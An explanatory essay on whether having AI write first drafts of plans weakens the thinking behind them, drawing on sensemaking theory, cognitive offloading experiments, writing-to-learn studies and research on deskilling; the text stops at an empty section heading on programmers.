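# Does AI drafting undermine the thinking behind plans? Sensemaking, cognitive offloading and the evidence from professional writing

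## Sensemaking, planning and cognitive offloading

AI drafting means having a generative model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text on request, write the first full version of a document, which a person then accepts or edits. The debate is mostly about documents in which an organisation decides what to do, such as strategy papers, business plans and policy memos. Whoever wrote one used to have to settle what the organisation wanted and what stood in its way. A model can now produce a presentable version in seconds. Research that predates the technology helps in examining whether this removes only the labour of writing or some of the thinking as well. The concept of sensemaking comes from the study of organisations, while cognitive offloading and the gap between performing well and learning come from experimental psychology.

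### AI drafting at work

A worker types a request into an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft's Copilot, perhaps with some notes or figures, and gets back a whole draft. The worker then edits it by hand or asks for changes in ordinary language. A request for a two-page brief on whether to open a second warehouse can leave out what the warehouse is for, how much risk the firm will bear and which alternatives matter, because the model will fill those gaps with text that reads well. The worker can decide all of this beforehand but doesn't have to.

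Writing is one of the most common uses of AI tools, and the most common at work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) summarise the usage studies in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. One study of a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations found that nearly 80% of use was for writing, practical guidance or finding information, and that writing was the main use in work-related messages. The researchers note similar patterns across millions of conversations with Claude and with the business version of Copilot. These counts cover writing of every kind, from requests for a complete plan to requests for a smoother second paragraph. AI drafting in the strict sense must therefore be less common than the totals suggest, and the counts don't show how many strategy papers began as a model's draft.

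### Sensemaking

Sensemaking is the process by which people turn an unclear situation into an account they can act on. Karl Weick, the American theorist who brought the idea into the study of organisations in the late 1960s, wanted to shift attention from decisions to what gives them meaning. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) repeats the definition he and two colleagues published in 2005: "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". He also describes the process as a loop in which flux leads to hunches, hunches to words, words to actions, and actions back to flux, because they change the situation.

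A manager faces flux when orders fall in two regions and rise in a third. Suppose she has a hunch that a rival's delivery times are part of the cause. Writing "we are losing the customers who need parts within a day" gives her a problem she can act on, but it also pushes price and quality into the background. The firm spends money on faster delivery, and she then has to make sense of the results. Weick calls putting hunches into words crucial, and AI drafting can take over that step.

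Sensemaking is retrospective, in that people understand what they are doing by looking back at what they have already done or said. Weick borrows this idea from Kierkegaard, who held that people live life forwards and understand it backwards. If he is right, people often find their goals in their own earlier actions and sentences instead of having them fully formed beforehand. The argument that writing a plan produces its goals starts from this idea.

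Sensemaking is also social, even for someone working alone. In Weick's account, people make their past actions look sensible to themselves and to those they feel accountable to, so the manager drafting her memo is already justifying her actions to the finance director.

Plausibility drives sensemaking more than accuracy does. Weick's example is from April 1994, when two F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq and killed 26 people. Scott Snook, who analysed the incident, concluded that the pilots had not so much decided to fire on friends as acted on what the situation meant to them, and that he might have done the same in their place. Their account of the situation was plausible enough to act on, but it was wrong. A manager who writes every word of her own plan can likewise come away with a firm, coherent and mistaken view.

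Weick's 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations* lists four more properties. People's sensemaking is tied to their identity, their own actions help create the situation they are interpreting, the process never stops, and they work from a few cues picked out of many. Scholars have still not settled on a single definition. Some place sensemaking inside one person's head and others in conversation. This matters for AI drafting because a model might spare an individual the work without changing the meeting about the draft.

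### Plans and planning

A plan is a document, and planning is the work of choosing goals and means that leads to it. The best-known statement of the difference is Dwight Eisenhower's, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", which the Eisenhower Library traces to a speech of 14 November 1957. He said he had heard it long before in the Army. Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything* transcribes the passage in which he explains it. An emergency is by definition unexpected, he said, so the first thing to do is to throw the plans out of the window, but people who have not been planning cannot then start to work intelligently. He valued planning for what the planners know once the plan has failed, and a document that somebody else wrote would not by itself give them that knowledge.

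Eisenhower was talking about emergencies, though, and many plans have more ordinary uses. Mintzberg (1994) notes in *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning* that written plans coordinate people and inform financiers, suppliers and government agencies. These uses depend on the document itself.

Mintzberg, a management professor at McGill University, uses the word "planning" more narrowly than Eisenhower did, to mean formal analysis: breaking a goal into steps and working out the expected result of each. He wanted to rename it "strategic programming" and contrasted it with strategic thinking, in which managers synthesize what they have learned from experience into a sense of direction. He describes the planner as the person who stays behind with the chief executive after a meeting and is asked to clean up the decisions and package them neatly. A language model looks well suited to that job,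 but Mintzberg thought even the packaging required a good deal of interpretation, because nuance and qualification can be lost when a broad vision of capturing a market becomes a target of a 35% share. He also quotes Arie de Geus, once head of planning at Royal Dutch/Shell, who held that the real purpose of planning is to change decision makers' mental models.

### Cognitive offloading

People have always used things outside the head to save mental work. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this practice as using "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" to reduce mental load. Examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Asking a model for a draft also fits the definition, but it offloads much more. Unlike a shopping list, which holds items the shopper has already chosen,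 a machine-written plan can contain choices that no person has made.

People do not always offload wisely. They do it more when a task is demanding or when they doubt their own ability. Risko and Gilbert add that these judgements of ability can be wrong, according to the key points in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) reviews later experiments on reminders, in which offloading usually improved immediate performance. But people tended to offload more than they needed to, and those who had earlier been allowed to offload went on doing it more.

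The downside of cognitive offloading is clearest in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), which reports three laboratory experiments with 172 students each. In Experiment 1, students used a tablet to copy 20 patterns, each made of 12 pictures of everyday objects, from one window into another. They could see only one window at a time. Students who looked back often and held little in mind were using the screen in place of memory. For half of the students, the window with the pattern took two seconds to open, a delay meant to discourage looking. After two short tests of another kind, the students took an unannounced memory test in which they had to rebuild each pattern from 24 pictures, half of them new.

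Students with instant access looked 3.6 times per pattern, against 2.3 for those with the delay. They finished sooner, in 49 seconds against 55 excluding the waiting time, and made no more errors. But they later put only 5.9 of the 12 pictures back in the right place, against 7.1. That gap is about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of scores within a group), which by convention falls between a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

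In Experiment 2, the researchers warned half the students that their memory would be tested, because students who expect no test have little reason to remember anything. Each pattern now had eight pictures. Warned students looked back less and remembered about one more picture per pattern. Instant access still reduced recall by about one picture in both groups. Warned students remembered 5.2 pictures with instant access and 6.3 with the delay, while unwarned students remembered 4.2 and 5.2.

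In Experiment 3, half of the students had to offload as much as the task allows, copying only one picture per look. The others could look as often as they liked, without any delay. The researchers again warned half of each group.

| Group in Experiment 3 | Looks per pattern | Seconds per pattern | Pictures put back in place, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to choose, not warned | 3.7 | 43 | 4.7 |
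| Free to choose, warned | 3.8 | 45 | 5.2 |
| Forced to offload, not warned | 12.4 | 35 | 1.8 |
| Forced to offload, warned | 12.3 | 45 | 4.2 |

Students who were forced to offload without a warning remembered very little. Those forced to offload with a warning were the only group to recover most of the loss. They no longer differed reliably from the free choosers in placing pictures, although they still recognised fewer of them. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that the warned students used their freed capacity to memorise. This seems to have taken time, since they spent ten seconds more on each pattern than the unwarned students under the same rule, and so finished no faster than the people who had offloaded far less.

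The participants were students copying pictures for about an hour, which is very different from writing a strategy paper. A manager who expects the board to question her resembles the warned students, which is a reason for optimism. But every student had to handle every picture to finish the task, however often they looked, whereas a manager can accept a page of generated text without reading it.

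*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closer to AI drafting, though it studies code rather than prose. Its 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one piece of code themselves and produced another with a chat assistant. They then searched both for errors that the researchers had planted. Citing the copying experiments, the researchers did not mention the search beforehand, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. Participants wrote significantly faster with the assistant, but they found 11% more of the planted errors in the code they had written themselves and finished that search 20% faster. The sample is small and the average difference modest, but participants who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

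### Performance and learning

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, separate learning, a relatively permanent change in understanding or skill that a person can carry to new situations, from performance, which an observer can measure during training. Performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. Early research on animals and motor skills found learning with no visible change in performance. Conversely, *Feedback at Test Can Reverse the Retrieval-Effort Effect* recounts that some conditions bring rapid improvement without lasting learning, while some obstacles that seem to slow people down help them retain more. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties. The standard example is recalling material from memory, which helps more than rereading it, and the two-second delay in the copying task worked in much the same way.

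Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, apply this to AI in organisations. They distinguish assisted performance, which is how well a person does with the tool, from retained competence, which is how well the same person does later without it. For example, an AI assistant improved the assisted performance of 5,172 customer-support agents, raising the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Measuring retained competence requires taking the tool away. The agents kept part of their gain during system outages, so a drop in retained competence is not inevitable.

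When competence does suffer, it can happen in two ways. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, and never-skilling is failing to acquire one because a tool did the practice. A consultant who has written proposals for twenty years may deskill if she stops writing them. A graduate who has had a model write every proposal since his first week never developed the skill. Testing the consultant before and after she stopped would reveal her loss. The graduate would score low both times, so his deficit would show only in a comparison with people who trained without the tool. Riva and colleagues accordingly distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds the skill. The same request to the same model can do either, depending on the user's experience.

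Critics who follow Weick argue that people form their goals while drafting, so a plan that AI writes for them may not express anyone's intentions. Critics concerned with cognitive offloading argue that people who hand over the mental work of drafting gradually lose the skill or never acquire it. Defenders argue that people still do the thinking, either before anyone starts writing or while briefing the model and judging its output.

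## The case that writing a plan is how people work out their goals

Many people who write for a living believe that they find out what they think by writing. The American novelist Flannery O'Connor said she wrote because she didn't know what she thought until she read what she had said. Tim Requarth, who writes about AI tools in science, quotes her in The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* and gives an example. A researcher is writing the aims of a grant proposal. They seemed clear in her head, but she can't make the logic work on the page. After an hour of rearranging, she realises that the problem was in her thinking and that she couldn't see it until she tried to write.

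A plan raises the stakes because it states what its writer wants. If Weick is right that sensemaking looks backwards, a manager may learn her own goals from her own draft, and somebody else's draft can't teach her that. Spelled out, the argument against AI drafting has four claims:

1. Drafting a plan does mental work. It forces the writer to choose between things she would like to have together, and it exposes conflicts she hadn't noticed.
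2. A writer who receives a finished draft does less of that work.
3. Writing the prompt and checking the result do not replace it.
4. Decisions and later action suffer.

Even if writing a plan is hard thinking, skipping it may do no harm. The claim that it is hard thinking and the claim that skipping it does harm therefore need separate evidence, and there is less evidence for the second.

### A charity that must cut £60,000

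An invented example makes the claims concrete. A charity has a budget of £400,000 and runs three programmes. A lunch club for older people costs £160,000 a year and has 800 members, which is £200 each. A debt-advice service costs £120,000 and helps 600 clients, also at £200 each. A mentoring scheme for teenagers leaving care costs £120,000 and takes 40 of them, at £3,000 each. The local council offers debt advice too, but nobody else in the town mentors care leavers. A grant has ended, and the director must cut £60,000. If costs fall in step with the number of people helped, these are three of her options:

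| Where the £60,000 comes from | Who loses a place | The goal behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% from every programme | 120 lunch-club members, 90 debt clients, 6 teenagers | None that anyone has stated |
| Mentoring | 20 teenagers | Help as many people as possible |
| Debt advice | 300 clients, who could try the council | Do what nobody else does |

Suppose the director writes the plan herself. "We will protect the work that matters most" comes easily, but in the next sentence she has to say which work that is, and she finds she has two answers. She has always told donors that the charity helps as many people as it can, which points to cutting the mentoring scheme. She has also told them that it goes where nobody else will, which points to cutting debt advice. She could say both while there was enough money, but now she has to choose between them.

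Suppose instead that she asks a model for a two-page plan to save £60,000 while protecting the charity's mission. It could easily return a 15% cut to every programme, with a paragraph on efficiency and another on supporting the most vulnerable. The sums are right and the tone suits the trustees, so she tidies a few phrases and sends it on. But she has in effect decided that each programme matters in proportion to its current budget, which nobody at the charity believes, and the two promises to donors still conflict. When another £20,000 disappears in the autumn, she has to start again, whereas she would have known where to look for the money if she had chosen between the promises.

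The model could also have begun with the question "If you could keep only one programme at its present size, which would it be, and why?" If she answers mentoring, because those teenagers have nowhere else to go, she has made the choice and the model can write the rest with little loss. She could still avoid choosing by asking the model which programme it would keep.

The director could also avoid the choice without AI, by writing "15% across the board" herself when she is tired. "Forces" in claim 1 is therefore too strong. Drafting gives writers a chance to choose, and psychologists have studied for decades why some take it and others don't.

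### Telling and transforming

Around 1980, the American researchers Linda Flower and John Hayes proposed a model of composition with three basic processes. Planning covers generating ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating turns ideas into text, and revising covers rereading and changing it. Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) explain in *Discovery Through Writing* that writers can return to planning at any moment instead of going through the processes once in order, so a writer can set a new goal halfway down page two. Researchers who asked people to think aloud while writing found that experts built a more elaborate picture of the problem than novices did, and planned and revised more.

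Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia turned this contrast into two models in 1987. In knowledge telling, writers put down what they remember in the order it comes to mind and make only cosmetic revisions. Flower and Hayes described children's approach as "if you can think it, it goes in the paper". In knowledge transforming, writers test what they might say against what they want the text to achieve, which changes both the text and their understanding of the subject. The director who lists three programmes and takes 15% off each is telling, while the one who goes back after finding that her second sentence contradicts her first is transforming. A good deal of routine office writing is probably telling, so a worker who hands it to a model loses little thinking.

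Baaijen and Galbraith point out that earlier researchers had mostly assumed, without measuring it, that writers' understanding grows in this way. They recruited 84 students at the University of Groningen, in the Netherlands, and analysed the results of 78. Each student spent ten minutes listing ideas about whether society's growing dependence on computers and the internet was a good thing. For the next five minutes, one randomly chosen group made a structured outline, while the others wrote one sentence summing up their opinion. All the students then had 30 minutes to write an article for the university newspaper, while software recorded each keystroke. Immediately before and after writing, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they knew about the topic. Two experienced writing tutors graded the articles.

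Students who jumped around and reorganised their text reported larger gains in understanding than students who wrote straight through, although the correlation was weak (0.24). Among those who had started from a single sentence, the ones who wrote in quick bursts and revised as they went reported larger gains than the ones who composed each sentence carefully. Students who had made an outline generally reported little gain, though their articles were, if anything, better. Overall, an article's grade was unrelated to how much its writer felt she had learned.

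These results support claim 1 because they suggest that composing can change what writers think they understand, especially when they haven't fixed the structure beforehand. An AI draft fixes the structure far more completely than a five-minute outline does, so it is reasonable to expect smaller gains from people who start with an AI draft. However, nobody in the experiment started from someone else's text.

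But the outline result weakens the case for traditional planning. Managers often write plans to a template with the headings already in place, and on this evidence they may get little out of it. The measure is also subjective, since writers rated their own understanding. Baaijen and Galbraith defend it with earlier studies in which such ratings correlated at about 0.7, under specific conditions, with the number of new ideas that writers had afterwards. Even so, people can feel that they understand a topic better and be wrong, and a study of 78 students writing on one topic is weak evidence about strategy papers.

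The lack of a link between the quality of a text and its writer's understanding matters in offices, where colleagues see only the finished document. A trustee who reads a well-organised plan can't infer that its author thought hard about it, even if the author wrote every word. In *The Work of Writing*, Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) trace the problem to a conflict between working out a view and presenting it to readers. Writers who are working out their own view follow an organisation that is implicit in what they know, whereas readers need an explicit one. This would explain why the draft that helps its writer most is often one that others wouldn't want to read.

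### Tests of what writers learn

Studies of school pupils measure learning with tests rather than self-reports. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments with 6,235 pupils in grades 1 to 12. In each experiment, one group wrote about the subject as part of their lessons, and a comparison group had the same amount of teaching on the same content. Pupils who wrote did 0.30 standard deviations better (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.41). *Learning through writing* (2023), a review for teachers by the German research group Clearing House Unterricht, explains that this means more than 61% of the pupils who wrote did better than the average pupil in the comparison group.

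Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023) reports an effect of 0.21 in the stricter studies, which assigned pupils at random, and 0.42 in the rest, so the true effect may be nearer 0.2 than 0.3.

The meta-analysis found no statistically significant differences between types of writing task, though the gaps ran in the direction Bereiter and Scardamalia would expect. Tasks that prompted pupils to reflect on their own thinking had an effect of 0.40, against 0.15 for tasks without such prompts. Writing meant to make pupils evaluate something had an effect of 0.44, against 0.16 for writing meant to build knowledge and comprehension. These large gaps would support the critics of AI drafting, because a plan is mostly evaluation, but with so many comparisons some gaps of this size will turn up by chance.

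One of the pooled studies followed 73 pupils in four tenth-grade biology classes. All of them wrote an article explaining a biotechnology topic to younger pupils. Two classes then developed their ideas further in a short newspaper article, while the other two spent the same time on activities such as worksheets and copying from the board. Eight weeks later, the classes that had written twice were ahead by 1.09 standard deviations. That is a very large effect, but it comes from only four classes, and copying from the board is a weak comparison.

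The pupils in all these studies were learning material their teachers already knew, and the tests had right answers, whereas the charity director has no right answer to check her plan against. The comparison groups did other classwork or wrote less, but a manager with an AI draft reads and edits a full text on the subject she has to understand. The 0.30 figure is good evidence that writing about a subject helps people understand it, but it is not an estimate of how much understanding they lose when AI writes the draft.

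Some of the school research points the other way. Holdinga et al. (2021) studied students writing about history and found that planning affected the quality of their texts but not of their thinking. They concluded that historical thinking and writing appear to be separate processes. Both results could be true if writing helps people learn content but does less for their reasoning about it. That would weaken claim 1, which is about reasoning.

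### Planning as learning

Managers make a similar argument, though more about planning than prose. Arie de Geus, the Shell planner whom Mintzberg quotes, set it out in "Planning as Learning" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1988). *Arie de Geus*, a strategy+business interview with him, summarizes the article as arguing that a company can lose its assets or have its ideas stolen and still stay ahead if it can keep rethinking its purpose and methods. By 1988, according to O'Reilly's *Intent Is No Guarantee of Learning*, Shell's planners had stopped seeing their job as producing a documented view of the business environment five or ten years ahead and had set out to help managers learn.

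De Geus describes the process in *Strategy Reviews as Learning*. A Shell business with a long-standing problem could hire a small team of internal consultants, who interviewed 15 to 25 people in private for one to two hours each. They used a stock of seven open questions. The first was usually which three things the manager would ask the oracle of Delphi about the business, and another was what he would like written on his tombstone. The consultants sorted the answers into three groups. Two of these were a list of things that needed doing, which was usually complete by about the twelfth interview, and the beliefs that nobody questioned, such as the conviction that Shell was good only at big business.

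The last group was the dilemmas, pairs of equally desirable goals that the business couldn't pursue at the same time. The standard example was growth against a healthy balance sheet, with half of the management team defending each. De Geus says teams were relieved to hear that both halves were right, because they could then discuss how to reach the goals one after the other. The charity director faces the same kind of dilemma between helping the most people and going where nobody else will.

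This is the best illustration of claim 1 in the management literature, but the managers only answered questions while somebody else did the writing. If Shell's experience is a guide, having to tell a persistent questioner what one wants exposes conflicts between goals, and writing a draft is only one way to expose them. Shell's experience also gives some support to claim 2. De Geus warns against having a specialist build the computer model of a team's business in a back room, because the managers may not recognise the result as their own picture of reality. At best, he expects, they will then treat it as a game to win and learn nothing from it. A language model's plan is similarly produced away from the people it is for.

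The results were mixed. The consultants worked with about 40 operating companies and business units over four years, and managers made many difficult decisions after the reviews. But checks two or three years later found no trace of the more systematic methods in the companies that had used them. Top management also worried that local managers were calling in the consultants whenever they met a real difficulty. Managers were evidently tempted to outsource the hard part of planning long before AI could draft plans.

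Mintzberg supports the argument only in part. Planning in his narrow sense works on strategies "which companies already have" (Thinkers50, *Mintzberg On Strategic Planning*), so nobody finds goals by doing it. In *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, Mintzberg (2014) describes asking dozens of groups of managers how closely their company's actual strategy over five years had matched the intended one. A few say closely, a few say hardly at all, and most choose something in between. He takes this to mean that strategy-making is partly "deliberate" and partly "emergent", with companies learning some of their strategy as they go. The emergent part comes from solving unexpected problems and spotting opportunities, and writing paragraphs contributes little to it.

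He does give critics of AI drafting one of their best arguments, though he was writing in 1994 about formal planning systems: "If the system does the thinking, the thought must be detached from the action". Applied to a language model instead of a planning department, this is nearly claim 4.

Amazon's practice more closely reflects the idea that prose itself matters. Its executives write narrative memos of up to six pages for important meetings instead of slides, and Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, argued that writing in full sentences demands clearer thinking than bullet points do. Amazon's success is weak evidence that the memos work, because the company does many other unusual things.

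### The first draft trap

Current critics focus mostly on claims 2 and 3. In law, Martin (2026) describes a "First Draft Trap" in *The AI Law Professor*. Tom Martin teaches at Suffolk University Law School and runs a legal technology company, LawDroid, so he does not object to AI as such. He argues that a lawyer who starts from a generated draft has made the most important decision of the project without noticing, because the draft comes with a theory of the case and a way of framing it. In his view, everything afterwards is editing, which "no matter how rigorous, is not the same as thinking".

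Martin's explanation is anchoring, the tendency of a first number or idea to pull later judgements towards it. In a classic experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1974, the random number at which a wheel stopped influenced people's later estimates of an unrelated quantity. Martin reasons that a draft must be a much stronger anchor because it is plausible and well organised and sounds like a lawyer. He may be right, but he cites no experiment on drafts, and a draft also contains reasons that a lawyer has time to dispute, which could weaken the anchor.

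His example of what gets lost is more persuasive. When a junior lawyer brings a memo to a senior partner, the partner contributes by noticing what it leaves out, such as an argument nobody considered or a framing that would suit this particular judge. Editing a draft directs attention to what is on the page, so the charity's trustees can argue for an hour over whether 15% is the right figure without asking why the cut should be even.

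Martin advises lawyers to describe the matter to the model and ask for three fundamentally different ways to frame it, with the strongest argument for each and its most serious weakness. The lawyer then asks which one best fits the client's goals, and tells the model not to write a draft yet. This is sensible advice, but it weakens the case that people work out their goals by writing, because a lawyer who follows it still doesn't compose anything. She chooses from a list that the model has written, perhaps adding an option of her own. If that is enough to keep her judgement intact, then the harm in AI drafting comes from starting with a single version, and she doesn't need to write the prose herself.

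*AI and Knowledge Work*, a May 2026 blog post for the American Planning Association, makes claim 3, that prompting and checking don't replace the lost work, about urban planners. Its author, Maisie Westerfield, is a former intern at the association. She discusses a finding that generative AI shifts critical thinking towards verifying information, fitting the model's answers into the work and supervising the task. Westerfield agrees that these are important, but says planning requires other thinking too. Planners learn from what other communities have done, and the best of them are good at adapting it to their own. She fears that overreliance on AI will remove the local detail from their solutions. She tells planners to use the tools with care, and their leaders to understand the downsides before deciding how staff should use them.

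The research she cites is largely correlational. For example, people who use generative AI more pay less critical attention to their tasks, but they may use it most for tasks they already considered unimportant, which would produce the same correlation. Her stronger point is conceptual. Checking a draft means comparing it with something, such as a source, a budget or a goal. The charity director can check that the cuts add up to £60,000, but she can't check that they serve the right goal until she has decided what the goal is. Prompting has the same limitation, because "protect our mission" gives the model no guidance if the mission contains two conflicting goals.

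Requarth adds a practical reason to doubt that people will step in when it matters. A writer who is stuck may be tired, may know what she means but lack the words, or may have a gap in her reasoning. Only the gap calls for more struggle, but all three feel the same at the time. She may be able to tell them apart afterwards, if an insight emerged, but she has to decide whether to ask for help before then. He says he has repeatedly misjudged this after 15 years as a professional writer: "The writing got done. The thinking didn't." His faculty voted to prohibit AI in thesis proposals and dissertations, knowing they couldn't enforce the rule, to signal that students should do this work themselves at least once. He admits there is no direct evidence of what happens to working scientists who hand over their writing to AI, and he suspects nobody will ever run the study.

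None of these critics wants to do without AI, and several want it to ask questions. USC Annenberg's *AI as 'Tool for thought'* asks where the thinking will happen if a model does the writing, and suggests the model could challenge the writer with other perspectives instead of writing the essay. Shell's consultants did much the same with their seven questions. One question about which programme to keep would have helped the charity more than the two pages did.

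The closest measured support for claim 2 so far is the programming experiment by Oertel and colleagues. But it measured how well people know a piece of work, and the participants had no goals to discover because the researchers had set the task.

### Does planning pay, and which part of it?

Decades of research comparing firms that plan with firms that don't might provide numbers to test claim 4, that decisions and later action suffer. *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991) combined 29 samples with 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. It argues that the true relationship was stronger, because the original studies had measured planning and performance badly. *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?* (Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa, 2010) combined studies of small firms, where many people suspected that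 planning wasted founders' time. It found that planning does help, by an amount that depends on how new the firm is and on the culture around it, and it recommends combining planning with learning.

A link between planning and performance can't show whether the process or the document predicts success, which is the important question for AI drafting. A founder who plans has usually both thought about her prices and rivals and produced a document to show the bank. If the firms that planned did better because of the thinking, a founder who gets her plan from a model will miss the benefit. If they did better because the document brought in a loan, the model's plan may work just as well and take less time to produce. Well-run firms may also be more likely to plan in the first place, in which case neither the thinking nor the document fully explains their better performance.

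A later meta-analysis separates the process of planning from the production of a formal plan. In *Of those who plan*, Brinckmann et al. (2018) used data on 8,095 people who led small and medium-sized firms and found that education and work experience relate differently to the two. This suggests that thinking a business through and writing it up are distinct activities that appeal to different people. But the study is about who plans, and it doesn't show whose firms did better.

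Claim 4 therefore rests mainly on Eisenhower's point about what planners still know after a plan fails. Firms were paying consultants to write their plans long before language models existed. Comparing those firms with ones whose managers wrote their own, especially in a year when both groups' plans had failed, would test the claim better than any correlation between planning and profit.

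## The case that handing over mental work wears down skill

A manager who has a model write one plan loses, at worst, what she would have learned from writing it. If she does this for years, she may also lose the ability to write a plan, and with it the ability to tell a good one from a bad one. According to the deskilling argument, this happens because skill needs practice and using the tool replaces that practice, so the person who has to check the tool's work becomes less and less able to do so. Writers on factories and control rooms made this argument long before anyone applied it to language models.

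### From the pin factory to the control room

Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) opens with a factory that divides pin-making into about eighteen operations. Smith admired how quick each worker became at his one task. But later in the book he wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations "has no occasion to exert his understanding" and so loses the habit. In 1832 Charles Babbage explained why owners liked dividing work this way. A craftsman who makes the whole pin must have enough skill for the hardest step, and the owner pays for that skill even during the easy steps. An owner who divides the job can pay for only the skill each step needs.

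Harry Braverman updated this argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith and pipefitter before going into publishing, rejected the prevailing view that new technology demands more and more skill. He argued that managers take over the decisions in a job and leave workers to carry them out, and that this had spread from assembly lines to clerical work. His critics reply that he overstated deskilling and neglected reskilling, in which people gain new abilities as they lose old ones.

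A director who asks a model for a plan doesn't fit Braverman's account neatly, because she gives up the decisions herself to save an afternoon, rather than having a boss take them from her. The reskilling reply also looks stronger in her case, since she may become good at briefing models and judging the results. But that reply holds only if people can judge plans well without writing any.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to doubt that. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants. Engineers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. This leaves the operators mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge explains why they will be bad at both.

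An operator who has only watched an automated plant for years may have become inexperienced again, yet he has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual. Diagnosing the fault takes knowledge that people retrieve easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge argues that they develop it only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Operators who run a plant by hand also carry a picture of its current state in their heads, and some came in up to half an hour before their shift to build one.

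Even a motivated person can't watch for rare events for much more than half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also asks how operators are supposed to know which of the computer's decisions to accept if the company installed it because it decides better than they do.

She also noticed that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand. They were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Ke and colleagues raise the same worry about medicine in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, warning of "never-skilling", where trainee doctors never acquire the skills in the first place. Riva and colleagues report that Ke's group calls the good results such trainees get with AI "false proficiency".

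Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator. She thought operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they so rarely step in. The equivalent for a manager would be to write some plans herself even though the model is faster.

### Testing people without the tool

The most discussed field study of deskilling is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics began routinely using software that detects polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. The study was observational, and the software was not generative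 AI.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) list serious objections to the study in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*: the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, the study covered only 19 doctors, and it did not report how long they took to withdraw the camera. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although both would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill. The study is a reason to investigate deskilling further, but it does not establish it.

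The pattern in aviation is older and better established. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that cockpit automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those mental skills are much closer to a planner's work than manual flying is.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of cause, though most cover much shorter periods. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils who were practising mathematics. Some had an open chatbot that could supply answers, some had a tutor built on the same model that gave hints, and some had no AI. According to *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026), the open chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then did 17% worse than the pupils without AI on an exam that everyone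 sat unaided. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no significant difference to exam scores.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop after only 10 to 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right.

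| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from the assistant. As a result, they excluded 43 of 163 people in the control group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

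The second experiment also suggests that the harm falls mainly on people who ask for answers. Of the people who had the assistant, 61% said they mainly used it that way, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and the 12% who said they never used it solved 89%. Ignoring the assistant can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more skilled or motivated to begin with. Similar differences may explain some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

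### Programmers who have to check the work

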